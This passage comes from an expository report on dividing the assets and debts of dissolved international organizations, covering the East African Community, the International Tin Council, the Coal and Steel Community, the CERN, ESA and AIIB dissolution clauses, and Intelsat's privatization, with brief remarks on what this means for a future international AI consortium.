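and a negative result means that the others owe it money. For Kenya this is $746.4 - 0.42 \times 1432.6$, or $144.7 million. Because the states shared the long-term debts of $344.4 million in the same 42:32:26 ratio, they could settle assets and debts separately without changing the outcome.

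Uganda's compensation was larger than the value of everything it held, but very little property changed hands under the agreement. Kenya and Tanzania kept their harbours, workshops and telephone exchanges, and Uganda's ownership interest in them became a claim for money.

### Dividing the wagons

The main exception was the railway's rolling stock, which could cross a border and which Uganda needed to run trains. Engineers and managers from the Kenyan and Ugandan railways met in Kampala in December 1982 under a British consulting engineer, with Tanzanian railwaymen as observers. They listed every coach and wagon in the two countries and every one scrapped since the division date.

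They left out vehicles at the end of their working life. If a railway had wrecked a vehicle that still had years of use in it, they counted it as part of that railway's allocation, so that a state that had kept more than its share could not pass on the losses from its accidents. They divided the remaining 6,863 vehicles by type, age and technical features, so that neither side could hand over only its worst wagons. Kenya got 402 coaches and 5,422 wagons, and Uganda got 107 coaches and 932 wagons. The agreement required Kenya to transfer vehicles to match this division.

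This worked because wagons are numerous and roughly interchangeable. Nothing similar was possible with a port.

### How Uganda was to be paid

Uganda negotiated a separate payment deal with each of its neighbours before the main agreement, and the two deals were quite different.

Kenya owed Uganda $144.856 million, including $120,000 for some equipment. It was to pay over eight years with 7% interest, starting with ten half-yearly instalments of $14.706 million and clearing the rest by July 1992. Cash would go to the Bank of Uganda's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. After consulting Kenya, Uganda could choose to take part of the money as Kenyan goods, services or property.

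The two governments first deducted what Uganda owed. They took off $8.7 million straight away, mostly because Kenya had overpaid on the Community's old loans. They also agreed to deduct Uganda's current debts to Kenya's government, state companies and private firms once officials had verified the sums.

Tanzania was to pay no cash. It deducted $10.2 million it had overpaid on the old loans from the $46.4 million it owed Uganda, and the rest reduced Uganda's debt to Tanzania under a loan agreement of December 1979, eight months after Tanzanian troops had driven Amin from Kampala. At least $55 million of Uganda's compensation, more than a quarter, took the form of cancelled debts. This was worth the full amount to Uganda only if it would otherwise have repaid those debts in full.

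Delay also favoured the states that held the assets, so Kenya in particular had little reason to hurry. The agreement valued the assets at 1977 prices, but interest ran only from the day of signature in 1984. At the agreement's rate of 7%, compounded yearly, interest for the years between would have added about $113 million to Uganda's $191 million. The agreement also included no charge for the use of the assets during those seven years.

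Kenya probably agreed to pay largely because of the debts. Under the old guarantees, a lender could pursue Kenya for Uganda's part of a loan, and the World Bank had shown in 1976 that it was willing to stop lending. The settlement replaced those guarantees with separate agreements between each state and each creditor, and each state promised to cover the others against claims for its own portion. Kenya also gained undisputed title to what it held. Uganda could withhold its consent to this arrangement, even though it had no means of taking a harbour.

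The agreement created an arbitration tribunal for later disputes, with one member from each state and a chairman from outside the region. A state could not block the tribunal by failing to name its member, because after three months the tribunal could sit without one. If the states could not agree on a chairman, the president of the World Bank would choose one. Any Community property discovered later would pass automatically to a board of the three central bank governors, who would look after it until the states decided what to do with it.

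### The survivors and the pensioners

The 1984 agreement kept five of the former Community's joint institutions going, including the East African Development Bank, the flying school at Soroti and a committee linking the region's universities. A 1987 protocol cut the list to these three and left their financing to further agreement. They may have been easier to keep than the corporations because none was a network that each state needed to control within its own borders. The bank's secretary served as the tribunal's first registrar.

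The former employees did less well. The Crown Agents, a British body that managed money for overseas governments, held about £21.8 million of the Community's pension and provident funds in London, and more was held in the three countries. Nobody knew whether the total was enough, so the agreement called for an actuarial study and postponed the final division until it was finished. In the meantime, the central bank governors would manage the London money by consensus.

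Each state was to pay the pensions of its own citizens who had retired by the division date, and to provide for the rights that those still working had built up. Most foreign staff were to claim from the state where they had last worked. A railwayman who had paid into a single regional fund now had a claim on one government, even if that government had not received enough of the fund to cover it. He could not take the matter to the tribunal, which heard only disputes between states, so he had to sue in a national court. Former employees in Tanzania were still suing in the 2000s.

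Uganda was slow to put the settlement into its own law. Its attorney general signed the memorandum for a bill in April 1988, and The Uganda Gazette published the bill as *The East African Community Mediation Agreement Bill, 1990* (1990). In September 2024 the government published another bill for the same purpose, to take effect retrospectively from 14 May 1984. The three states had been partners again since July 2000, when the treaty for a new East African Community came into force.

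## The International Tin Council and debts larger than the assets

The World Bank could pursue any of the three East African states for the Community's loans because all three had guaranteed them. The banks and metal brokers that dealt with the International Tin Council had no such guarantees. When the Council ran out of money in October 1985, it owed hundreds of millions of pounds, and its creditors spent the next four years trying to recover the debt from its members.

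The Council was based in London, and its members were 23 states and the European Economic Community. Under a series of treaties in force since 1956, it tried to keep the world price of tin within a set range. The members that produced tin, such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, had the same total voting power as the members that consumed it.

### Buying tin on credit

The Council set a floor price and a ceiling price for tin. When the price fell below the floor, the Council's buffer stock manager bought tin to push it up, and when the price rose above the ceiling, he sold. The Council could also restrict its producing members' exports. Such a scheme can roughly pay for itself if the floor and ceiling sit on either side of the price the market would reach anyway. If the floor is too high, the manager has to keep buying.

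The sixth and last treaty, of 1982, provided for a stock of 50,000 tonnes. Members were to pay for 30,000 tonnes, and the Council was to borrow against tin to buy the rest. But the members' initial contributions were worth only 19,666 tonnes at £7,084 a tonne, or about £139 million, according to Hansard (1985), the record of British parliamentary debates.

*Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory 1990) also describes how the Council controlled less and less of the market. Bolivia and the United States refused to join the sixth agreement, and Brazil had never been a member. Between 1980 and 1984 the members' share of world production fell from 74% to 52%. When members cut their exports, Brazilian mines and Asian smugglers sold more. The manager bought 51,665 tonnes of tin in 1982 alone.

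As his cash ran down, the manager relied on loans and forward contracts, which are promises to buy at a fixed price on a later date. A forward purchase takes tin off the market without using much cash at first, but the buyer bears the risk of a fall in price. If the manager agreed to buy 1,000 tonnes at £9,000 a tonne and the price fell to £6,000 by delivery, he would have to pay £9 million for tin worth £6 million. As long as the purchases held the price up, they also raised the value of the tin the Council already owned, which made its finances look healthy enough for it to buy more. Mallory calls the result "a virtual pyramid scheme".

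### Why the Council could not pay

The Council set its floor price in Malaysian ringgit, a currency linked to the US dollar, but did much of its buying in London in pounds. As the dollar rose, the floor price went from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985, and the Council used up its cash. When the pound recovered in April and May 1985, the price of tin in pounds fell, and so did the value of the tin that the banks held as security. The banks asked for more tin, but the manager could not find enough.

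A lower floor price would have limited the losses. Canada recommended one, but Malaysia objected and had enough votes among the producers to block it. In May 1985 the Council's executive chairman warned the members that the market might collapse and leave debts they would ultimately have to pay. Producing countries agreed in September to plan a £60 million injection, but none of the money arrived. On 24 October, after the banks had frozen the Council's credit, the manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say he was suspending operations.

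A confidential auditors' report, which reached the City of London in December, put the Council's gross liabilities at £897 million. It owed about a third of this to sixteen banks and other financial institutions, and the rest to thirteen brokers. The Council had tin to set against these debts, but the 120,819 tonnes, including forward purchases, equalled about eight months of world consumption and were far too much to sell quickly. Each £1,000 fall in the price per tonne cut the tin's value by roughly £121 million, and by March 1986 the price was below £4,000. The creditors therefore shared an interest in selling slowly, although each had reason to sell before the others.

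In *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989), the House of Lords judges quote the treaty's detailed article on liquidating the buffer stock. The manager was to set aside enough money to repay the loans, selling tin if necessary, and then refund each member's share. The drafters made no provision for debts greater than the value of the stock. They took more care with the Council's obligations to its staff, which another article let it meet by raising extra contributions from members.

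### The failed rescue and the race for assets

The creditors proposed a new company, "Newco", to take over the Council's tin and debts and sell the tin over three years. They asked governments for £200 million and offered £50 million from the brokers and £20 million from the banks, along with new loans. Most members conditionally supported a revised version, but Indonesia and Thailand rejected it on 6 March 1986. Indonesia complained that its £15 million contribution was out of proportion to what it would gain. The next day a British minister told Parliament that the United Kingdom had been ready to accept its share of the liabilities and had urged the other members to do the same (Hansard 1986).

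The creditors who acted first then did best. The Council had waived its immunity in its loan agreement with Standard Chartered Bank, so the bank could sue, and it settled for 874 tonnes of tin and £1.2 million. Lazmet, a broker, had received 800 tonnes it had not yet paid for, and kept 500. When other banks sought similar deals, the Council had no free assets left to offer.

Insolvency law exists largely to prevent this kind of race: a court-appointed liquidator shares the assets among creditors under fixed rules. In November 1986 one of the brokers, Amalgamated Metal Trading, asked the English High Court to wind up the Council as an unregistered company. The brokers hoped that a liquidator would also demand contributions from the members. Mr Justice Millett struck out the petition in January 1987, ruling that Parliament had not meant the winding-up rules for companies to cover a body that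 states had created by treaty. The Court of Appeal agreed, and the petitioner did not pursue the point further.

### The attempt to reach the members

The other claims went to the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, which dismissed them all on 26 October 1989. It based its decision on a 1972 British order that gave the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate". Parliament had never made the tin treaty itself part of English law.

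The creditors argued first that the Council was only a name under which its members traded, so the members had made the contracts themselves and were jointly liable, each for the full debt. The judges held that a body able to own land and make contracts in its own name must be a legal person separate from its members, and that the brokers and banks had contracted only with the Council.

As a fallback, the creditors argued that even if the Council was a separate legal person, its members had to pay if it defaulted. They pointed out that a Scottish partnership has its own legal personality, yet its partners are liable for its debts. The judges accepted that Parliament could have created something similar for the Council, but found nothing in the 1972 order to suggest that it had.

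The banks also argued that, under international law, states that set up an organization to do business with outsiders guarantee its debts unless the treaty clearly says otherwise. This argument had persuaded Lord Justice Nourse, one of the three judges in the Court of Appeal's *J.H. Rayner (Mincing Lane) Ltd. v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988). In the House of Lords, Lord Oliver found it attractive at first but rejected it for two reasons. First, English courts cannot enforce rights that come only from a treaty Parliament has not made into law, and he accepted that this would be so even if the members had promised in the treaty to underwrite every debt. Second, he thought the creditors had failed to show that any such rule existed. The scholars who supported it had mostly written after the Council's collapse, and they left unclear whether members should pay equally or in proportion.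 Sixteen treaties for other organizations expressly excluded members' liability, which might suggest that members would otherwise be liable, but many more did not mention it.

The last theory was that the Council had acted as the members' agent, which would make the members the real parties to its contracts. This too depended on interpreting the treaty. The brokers had a further difficulty because the standard London Metal Exchange contract described both sides as principals, meaning that each acted for itself.

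Maclaine Watson, another broker, tried an indirect route. It asked the court to appoint a receiver, who would take over any right the Council had to be reimbursed by its members and use it to collect the money. The judges refused because any such right would have to come from the treaty.

The decision is therefore stronger authority on English law than on international law. The judges said the creditors had not proved an international rule, but they would have dismissed the claims even if one existed. A court in a country where treaties take effect without legislation might have had to examine more fully whether such a rule existed.

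Lord Templeman's practical objection applies beyond this case. If the creditors had won, they would all have collected from the British government, which would then have had to recover the money from the 23 other members. Some members might have offered an equal share, others only the percentage they had paid into the stock, and others nothing.

### A settlement at about a third

In December 1989, two months after losing in the House of Lords, the creditors accepted a diplomatic settlement of £182.5 million from the members, who admitted no liability. The payment was due on 30 March 1990, and all known creditors of the buffer stock supported it, according to Hansard (1990). Mallory gives the claims as £513 million and says the settlement covered about 40% of them, but £182.5 million is just under 36% of that sum.

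The sum was less than the £200 million that the creditors had asked governments to put into Newco four years earlier. That plan would also have kept the tin off the market for longer and saved both sides most of the legal costs.

Mallory reports that Britain and Japan closed the final gap in the settlement by offering more than their shares in proportion to their original contributions. Britain had put £8 million into the stock, just under 6% of the total, so its proportionate share would have been about £10.5 million, but it agreed to pay up to £31.79 million. Britain had more to lose than most members, since the default had damaged a London market and many of the creditors were there.

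By then little remained of the Council. It had lost its remaining cash to court orders in July 1988 and had dismissed its staff. After the treaty expired in June 1989, the Council existed only as a legal entity with a chairman who could convene the members. The members moved its statistical work to a fund run by the UN's trade and development body, and governments were preparing a permanent tin study group to take over that work. The Council kept its debts and had to approve the settlement itself.

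### Should members have to pay?

The case for protecting members starts with the organization's status as a separate legal person. If members can own a share of the surplus without owning the building, it is at least consistent that they don't owe the debts. Joint liability might also give small states good reason not to join, since a state that had contributed 1% of the budget could face a claim for the entire debt. Members that did join would want a veto over every loan and contract, which would make it hard for the organization to act independently.

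Creditors can also protect themselves by demanding security or a guarantee, charging more, or refusing to deal. The Tin Council's banks took tin worth 125% of their loans as security, which suggests they were not relying on the governments alone. In February 1984 a Bank of England official told representatives of the London Metal Exchange not to assume that any government would step in if the buffer stock ran out of money. A few brokers later stopped taking the Council's business, but most continued.

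But the judges' comparison with a company leaves out many of the safeguards that make limited liability tolerable. A company's creditors can usually read its accounts and, if it fails, ask for a liquidator. The Council kept details of its trading even from its own members and refused to give evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into its collapse. Its immunity blocked many claims, and no court could wind it up. The members had therefore created a risky trading business without most of the usual safeguards for those who dealt with it.

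The members also had more warning than most outsiders. The chairman had told them in May 1985 that debts might be left over, and they controlled the floor price that was causing the losses. Lord Griffiths agreed that the creditors had no remedy in English law but thought they had suffered "a grave injustice". In 1944 a minister had assured Parliament it was inconceivable that a British contractor would be left without redress against an international organization. Lord Griffiths thought the just solution was for the governments to pay in proportion to their funding of the buffer stock.

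His proposal addresses much of the case for protecting members. A small state would not be exposed to the whole debt, and members would have a reason to supervise borrowing. But the proposal could still deter states from joining an organization that might run up very large debts, unless the treaty set a cap.

The argument that creditors can protect themselves is also much weaker for people who never chose to deal with the organization. A bank can ask for a guarantee before it lends, but someone injured by an organization's lorry, or by a system an AI consortium released, had no chance to ask for one.

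### The 1995 resolution

Six years after the judgment, the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, concluded in *The Legal Consequences for Member States of the Non-fulfilment by International Organizations* (1995) that states are not liable for an organization's debts merely because they are members. In its view, they can become liable through the organization's rules, through an undertaking of their own, or if the organization acted as their agent. General principles such as the abuse of rights may also make them liable in particular circumstances.

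The Institut opposed any general rule of member liability, mainly because such a rule would make organizations less independent and discourage states from founding new ones. But it recommended that organizations tell outsiders in advance whether the members stand behind their debts. If an organization doesn't, a court or tribunal should weigh that failure when deciding whether the members are liable.

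It goes further on dissolution, recommending that creditors have first call on the assets and that the organization's rules specify what happens to any remaining debts. If the rules don't cover this, the members should normally be taken to have accepted those debts in proportion to their contributions to the budget or capital. A state that withdraws less than a year before dissolution should still count as a member, so that it cannot avoid the debts by leaving.

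This is the contribution rule in reverse. With the symbols used earlier for contributions, assets and debts, member $i$ would owe

$$\ell_i = \frac{c_i}{C}\,(D - A).$$

In the earlier example, the members contributed 60, 30 and 10 million dollars. If they split a shortfall of 30 million in the same proportions, they would pay 18, 9 and 3 million. Under joint liability, the smallest contributor could face a claim for the whole 30 million.

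The Tin Council's treaty had the gap that this recommendation was meant to fill. But the Institut presented the recommendation as a desirable development rather than existing law, and made it apply when the organization's legal personality ends. Members could try to avoid it by leaving an insolvent organization as an empty shell, much as the Tin Council was in 1989.

### The International Law Commission's work

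The International Law Commission adopted a narrower test in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations. Under article 62, a member is responsible for an organization's wrongful act if it accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on its responsibility. Even then, the member is presumed to be answerable only if the organization fails to meet its obligations. Article 40 requires members to take any steps required by the organization's rules to enable it to pay compensation, so it adds little if the rules don't require any.

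These articles would probably not have helped the tin creditors. They concern breaches of international law, and failing to repay a loan made under English law is not in itself one. The Bank of England's warning would also have made it hard for the brokers to show that governments had led them to rely on government support.

The Commission has since turned to how people can bring claims against international organizations. On 29 May 2026 it adopted, on first reading, draft guidelines on settling disputes to which these organizations are parties (University of Vienna, *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties*, 2026). It had dropped the word "international" from the topic's title in 2023, which made room for disputes with private parties such as banks and contractors. One of its members, Oyarzabal (2026), complained in April that some of the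 guidelines for different types of dispute were virtually identical, so it was hard to see why the Commission had separated them.

Several of the tin brokers had already won their arbitrations, so they did not need the better procedures that would help creditors who cannot get a hearing. J.H. Rayner had an award of about £16 million against the Council in 1986, but the Council had no money to pay it.

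## Endings written in advance

The International Tin Council's founding treaty had detailed rules for returning a surplus to the members but none for sharing a deficit. Many other founding treaties cover both. The members of the European Coal and Steel Community knew its closing date from the start and agreed on what to do with its money more than a year beforehand.

### The Coal and Steel Community's fixed term

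Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the European Coal and Steel Community's founding treaty in Paris in April 1951. It came into force on 23 July 1952 for a term of fifty years. By the time it expired, all fifteen members of the Coal and Steel Community also belonged to the European Community, the core of what is now the European Union.

The Coal and Steel Community had raised most of its own money through a levy on coal and steel producers, not from government contributions. It had also lent to companies in the two industries, and some of those loans would still be outstanding after 2002. In its winding-up proposal, the European Commission (2000) forecast that the Community would have about €1.6 billion at the end. Some of this could not be spent yet, because the Commission had decided in 1996 to keep reserves covering every outstanding loan that no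 member state had guaranteed.

The governments settled what would happen to the money in the two-page *Protocol on the financial consequences of the expiry of the ECSC Treaty*, dated 26 February 2001 and published that year in the Official Journal of the European Communities. All the ECSC's assets and liabilities passed to the European Community on 24 July 2002, the day after the treaty expired. Only the income from the net worth was to be spent, through a new Research Fund for Coal and Steel, on research in "sectors related to the coal and steel industry".

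The transfer gave lenders a solvent new debtor instead of an organization with no assets. Losses came first out of the research money. Under the draft rules in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2000)519*, if a company defaulted on a Community loan, the Commission would charge the loss to the capital and then to that year's income.

The liquidation is still going on. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision laying down the measures necessary for the implementation of Protocol* (2026) gives August 2027 as the date from which the old Community should have no debts left to pay or collect. That is 25 years after the treaty expired, whereas the League's officials finished nearly everything in eighteen months.

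### How the fund came to spend its capital

The Commission invites research proposals every year and gives 72.8% of the money to steel and 27.2% to coal. Until 2016 it paid for this research from investment income alone, according to the European Commission's *Ex-ante Evaluation* (2025). But the rules required it to invest cautiously, and its returns fell along with interest rates. The capital was €1.5 billion at the end of 2018.

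In 2021 the member states let the Commission sell some of the assets so that it could spend €111 million a year until 2027. To earn that much from €1.5 billion, it would have needed a return of 7.4% a year, far more than safe bonds were paying. The states meant this sale of assets to be temporary, and under the amended text on EU Monitor, the Commission was to go back to preserving the assets' value after 2027. The investments lost money in 2022 and 2023, and the Commission had to sell assets to pay for all of the 2024 and 2025 programmes.

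The member states have now given up on preserving the capital. Under the reform the Council adopted on 29 June 2026, the Commission can spend up to €120 million a year from 2027 to 2033 and must allocate whatever remains in 2034. The Commission had wanted to finish in 2030, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament endorses EU Council’s position on Research Fund* (2026). ERA Portal Austria's *Council approves reform of Coal and Steel Research Fund* (2026) puts the total at roughly €800 million. That is half of what the Community left in 2002, before allowing for inflation. Seven years at the full €120 million would cost €840 million, so there may be little left for 2034 unless the investments do well.

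The Council of the European Union defends the change by arguing that neither the income nor a limited part of the capital could pay for a programme large enough to be useful. This is reasonable, since a permanent fund that can afford only a few small grants does not achieve much. But the 2001 protocol defines the Research Fund as the income from the assets, and the member states counted the proceeds of asset sales as part of the fund without amending that definition.

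They have also changed the purpose of the research. The earlier programme aimed to make coal and steel production cheaper, cleaner and safer. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the establishment of the Research Programme* (2026), which applies from January 2027, coal projects are to support the phasing out of coal and find new uses for old mines. Steel research can now include work with both civilian and military applications. The research still concerns sectors related to coal and steel, as the protocol requires, but a mining company that paid the levy in 1960 probably did not expect its money to help end coal mining.

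### What a dedicated fund solves

The contribution rule would have been awkward to apply to the Coal and Steel Community, because companies had paid the levy and many no longer existed by 2002. The members could have credited each state with the payments made by companies on its territory, but this would have favoured the founders and the states with the largest mines and steelworks. Austria, Finland and Sweden had joined only in 1995. By keeping the money together, the members avoided negotiating percentages, which had taken the East African states seven years.

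A fund also suits an organization whose debts will take decades to repay. If the fifteen governments had divided the €1.6 billion in 2002 and a large borrower had defaulted in 2010, someone would have had to ask all of them to return money. They could have kept the reserves and distributed them later, but until then the money would not have helped the industries that had supplied it.

This arrangement required a trustee that every member accepted and that would last for decades. The European Community had the same members and already employed the people who managed the money. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda had no such trustee in 1977, and by then they were unlikely to trust a joint body with an asset such as a port.

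The question of shares came back when the United Kingdom left the EU. Under the withdrawal agreement, the EU owed it a share of the Coal and Steel Community's net assets, payable in five yearly instalments from 2021. So the fund had only postponed the question, and any other state that left while capital remained could ask for the same treatment.

### Three clauses in force

Most international organizations have no closing date, so their founders can only write a clause for a dissolution that may never happen. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) includes one for CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The European Space Agency (ESA) adopted a similar clause in the 1970s, and the text is on its website. The *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank Articles of Agreement* (2015) has a much longer set of rules for closing the AIIB,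 a Beijing bank that lends for projects such as roads and power lines.

| | CERN | ESA | AIIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The members by agreement; automatic if fewer than five remain | The members by agreement; automatic if fewer than five remain | Two thirds of the governors, holding three quarters of the votes |
| Who liquidates | The state where the seat is | An authority that the Council appoints | The bank |
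| Order of payment | Members share only a "surplus", which implies that creditors come first | Members share only a "surplus", which implies that creditors come first | Creditors, then members |
| Key for the surplus | Total contributions since joining | Total contributions since joining | Capital stock held |
| Who covers a deficit | Current members, in proportion to their assessed contributions for that year | Current members, in proportion to their assessed contributions for that year | Members, up to the unpaid part of their subscriptions |
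| Members that left earlier | No share of the surplus | No share of the surplus; they still pay their part of earlier commitments | The bank buys back their shares at book value |

The CERN and ESA clauses support the contribution rule better than the League's example does, because states agreed to them in advance and have kept them. CERN's members would share a surplus "in proportion to the contributions actually made by them", which on a plain reading makes no adjustment for inflation. Nobody has had to apply either clause, so it is hard to know whether the older members would accept that.

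CERN's rules are a default that the members can replace by agreement when they dissolve the organization. The default still matters because each state knows what it would get if the talks failed. The East African states followed no default from their treaty, and each state's fallback was to keep whatever was on its territory.

The two clauses differ most on who handles the liquidation. CERN's seat is in Geneva, so Switzerland would be the liquidator, even though much of the laboratory's equipment is in France. ESA's Council would instead appoint an authority to negotiate with every state that hosts one of the agency's sites. ESA's legal personality "shall subsist for the purposes of the liquidation", much as the League's did.

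CERN's founding convention, as amended in 1971, also covers the end of a single programme. Members choose which programmes to join and owe nothing for those they never joined. Each programme has its own budget. If one closes, CERN's Council liquidates it and returns any surplus only to the states taking part at the time, according to what each has paid towards that programme.

### Different keys for a surplus and a deficit

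CERN and ESA share a surplus by what members have paid over the years, but a deficit by what they are due to pay in the current year. If $b_i$ is member $i$'s assessed contribution for the year and $B$ is the total for all members, then with $A$ for the assets and $D$ for the debts as before, the member owes

$$\ell_i = \frac{b_i}{B}\,(D - A).$$

The three members in the earlier example have paid in 60, 30 and 10 million dollars. Suppose the third joined recently and has a fast-growing economy, so that this year's assessments are 40%, 30% and 30%. The members would receive 18, 9 and 3 million from a surplus of 30 million, but would pay 12, 9 and 9 million towards a deficit of 30 million. The third member would therefore lose three times as much from a deficit as it would gain from a surplus of the same size.

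There is some logic to this, because both organizations base members' contributions mainly on national income, so a deficit falls on the states best able to pay it. New members also make a special payment on joining to cover their share of equipment the others have already bought, and the organizations normally use it to reduce the other members' contributions. This brings the newcomer's total contributions closer to those of older members, which increases its share of any later surplus.

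Because only current members count, the timing of a withdrawal can greatly affect what each member receives or owes. In the example, if the largest contributor left before the dissolution, the other two would receive 22.5 and 7.5 million of the 30 million surplus. If the members expected a deficit, each would have a reason to leave before the others. ESA's drafters reduced this incentive by making a departing state pay its share of the contracts the agency had already approved. CERN's members have to give notice, and their withdrawal takes effect only at the end of the following financial year.

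CERN must have at least five members, so if most of them wanted to dissolve it and a few refused, the majority could force its dissolution by leaving until only four states remained. But under the default rule, those four would share the entire surplus, so the majority would be better off paying the holdouts to agree.

### A bank that plans for its creditors

The bank's rules are more detailed about debts, probably because it has to borrow from investors who will read them. Members pay part of their subscribed capital up front and promise the rest. If the AIIB closes, it pays its creditors first from its assets and then from those promises, which remain binding until it has met every claim. Before paying any direct claims, its directors must arrange a proportional division among holders of both direct claims and contingent ones, such as a guarantee that no one has yet called on. The Tin Council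 had no such rule, and the creditors who acted fastest took its tin.

This arrangement also settles the question that the tin creditors took to the House of Lords. Each member's liability is limited, and a lender can calculate the limit in advance. The United Kingdom's total subscription, for instance, was $3,054.7 million.

Members receive nothing until the bank has paid its debts or set money aside for them and the governors have voted again to distribute the assets. A member that owes the bank money must settle its debt first. The bank can give different members different types of asset, such as cash to one and loans to another, provided it considers the terms fair.

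A state that leaves while the bank is operating does much better than one that leaves CERN. The bank buys back the state's shares at book value, but withholds payment while the state's government or public bodies still owe it money. The state may have to repay part of the price if loans made before it left later go bad. States can't easily escape a collapse by leaving just before it, because any state that left within the previous six months still counts as a member, though without a vote. The Institut de Droit International recommended a year. Three arbitrators hear disputes with former members, and with any member after the decision to close.

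Closing the bank and distributing its assets each require three quarters of the voting power. On the subscriptions listed in 2015, China, the host state, would have had about 26% of the votes, enough to block either decision on its own. While CERN and ESA have at least five members, they can dissolve only by agreement, so a large contributor has no more power to block the decision than a small one.

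### What the clauses leave out

These clauses were written for money and things that can be sold, such as buildings and equipment, but they leave out most of the practical problems even with these. None of the three includes a method for valuing a laboratory that no one wants to buy, or a rule on who pays to dismantle a large machine, although the founders of ITER, the fusion project in France, did agree on rules for decommissioning.

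Information raises a different problem, since many owners can have it at once. CERN has largely avoided this problem because it does no military work and must publish its findings or make them generally available. ESA publishes its scientific results too, but it also owns inventions and technical data. It must disclose these to its members, which can use them for their own purposes free of charge.

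By the time ESA closed, several members might already have complete copies of its engineering data. The surplus formula would not help much in deciding what to do about them. A state that had contributed 10% of the budget could receive 10% of the price of a building, but 10% of the drawings for a rocket engine would be useless to it. There would be nothing to divide if every member kept a full set, but if only some did, the others might want compensation, and the clause provides no way to set the amount.

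States that have already left complicate this further. Under the ESA convention, a departing member keeps the rights it acquired before its withdrawal took effect. These probably include the right to continue using data it has already received, and it has no duty to return or delete its copies. That makes sense for an agency that wants its members' industries to learn from its work, but it would be much riskier if the data could do serious harm.

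The clauses also do little to control how recipients use the assets. While ESA exists, its Council sets the rules for transferring technology outside the members' territories, and must take the agency's peaceful purposes into account. The dissolution clause does not assign this job to anyone else. A liquidator could perhaps attach conditions to a sale, but would not be there to enforce them after the liquidation.

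The bank's rules come closest to covering how members later use the assets they receive, but they benefit the recipient. A member that receives an asset has "the same rights with respect to such assets as the Bank enjoyed", so if the asset is a loan, the member can collect it on the same terms. But the member does not take on the bank's duty to use its resources for development.

The Coal and Steel Community's members restricted how its money could be used after it ended, and the restriction has partly held for more than two decades. It helped that the money was in a separate account. The Commission has to publish a balance sheet for the account every year, and the European Parliament and the EU's Court of Auditors can check the spending. Auditors can see when money leaves an account, but they may not notice when a file is copied, because the original stays in place.

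Published proposals for an international AI consortium contain little about how it would end, so its founders might well borrow one of these clauses. They would then have a formula for sharing the proceeds from selling its offices, but no rule on which members could keep a copy of the model weights or what they could do with it.

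## Intelsat and conversion into a company

If an organization earns its own income, its members can turn it into a company and take shares in it instead of dividing its property. The members of Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, did this in 2001. They also kept a small international organization to make sure the company continued to serve poor and remote countries. That organization still exists, but the company has since changed owners several times and gone through bankruptcy.

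### What the members owned

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat in 1964, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which considers Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project. By the late 1990s Intelsat had more than 140 member states, more than 20 satellites, and contracts with telephone companies and broadcasters around the world.

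Intelsat's rights to orbital positions were harder to classify. Its satellites sat in a ring high above the equator, where they kept pace with the Earth's rotation and so stayed over the same spot. Each needed a position in the ring and a set of radio frequencies free of interference from neighbouring satellites. Nobody can own a position, but a government can gain priority over later applicants by registering it with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecommunications. Intelsat's 1971 treaty defined property as anything to which "a right of ownership can attach", plus contractual rights, and a registered position is not clearly either.

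The members' financial stakes were easier to measure. Each government could name an investor, called a signatory, which was usually the national telephone company. The American signatory was COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up for the purpose. Signatories supplied the capital, paid charges for using the satellites and earned a return on what they had invested. If $u_i$ is signatory $i$'s use of the system and $U$ is everyone's use, its investment share was

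$$s_i = \frac{u_i}{U}.$$

Intelsat recalculated each signatory's share every year, with a minimum of 0.05%. Signatories whose shares had grown paid more capital, and the money went to those whose shares had shrunk. The price was book value, roughly what the assets had cost less depreciation and debts. If net assets were $2 billion on the books, a signatory whose share rose from 2% to 3% would pay another $20 million.

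A signatory's stake therefore depended on its current use of the system, whereas the League had added up everything a member had ever paid. This avoided comparing payments from different decades, because the signatories had settled their accounts along the way. But a telephone company that moved its calls to undersea cables in the 1990s sold most of its stake at book value and missed any higher price a buyer might later pay.

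### New Skies and the ORBIT Act

Forethought attributes the decision to privatize mainly to a loss of support in rich countries. Fibre-optic cables and regional satellites had given them alternatives, and Intelsat had to cut its prices to compete. Its rules forbade price discrimination, so it also had to cut prices in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The United States had also lost one of its original reasons for backing Intelsat, to win over developing countries during the Cold War.

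Competing satellite companies also complained that Intelsat had the immunities of an international organization and that many of its investors were telephone companies that controlled access to their home markets.

The members began with a partial conversion. In 1998 Intelsat moved five satellites, and a sixth under construction, to New Skies Satellites, a new Dutch company. It kept 10% of the shares and gave the rest to the signatories in proportion to their investment shares. The transfer tested conversion on part of the fleet, but it did little at first to satisfy those who wanted real competition, because New Skies and Intelsat had much the same owners.

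The US Congress then passed the ORBIT Act in March 2000. Congress could not dissolve an international organization or amend its treaty, so it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, to restrict Intelsat's business there unless it privatized on certain terms. The new company had to give up Intelsat's immunities and sell shares to the public, so that the old signatories would own less of it. Intelsat could hardly risk losing much of the American market, so one member's legislature largely set the terms of the conversion for all of them.

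### The transfer of July 2001

The member states adopted the treaty amendments in Washington on 17 November 2000, a week after the signatories had approved a change to their own agreement. Both dates appear in *Projet de loi 4912* (2023), the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies' file on a bill to approve the changes. Ratification was slow, and the amendments did not formally take effect until late 2004. The members went ahead with the conversion before then, much as the League's members had gone ahead when its powers were in doubt.

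On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its debts, satellites, customer contracts and other operating assets to Intelsat, Ltd., a new company registered in Bermuda. Each signatory received a fraction of the company's shares equal to its investment share in Intelsat.

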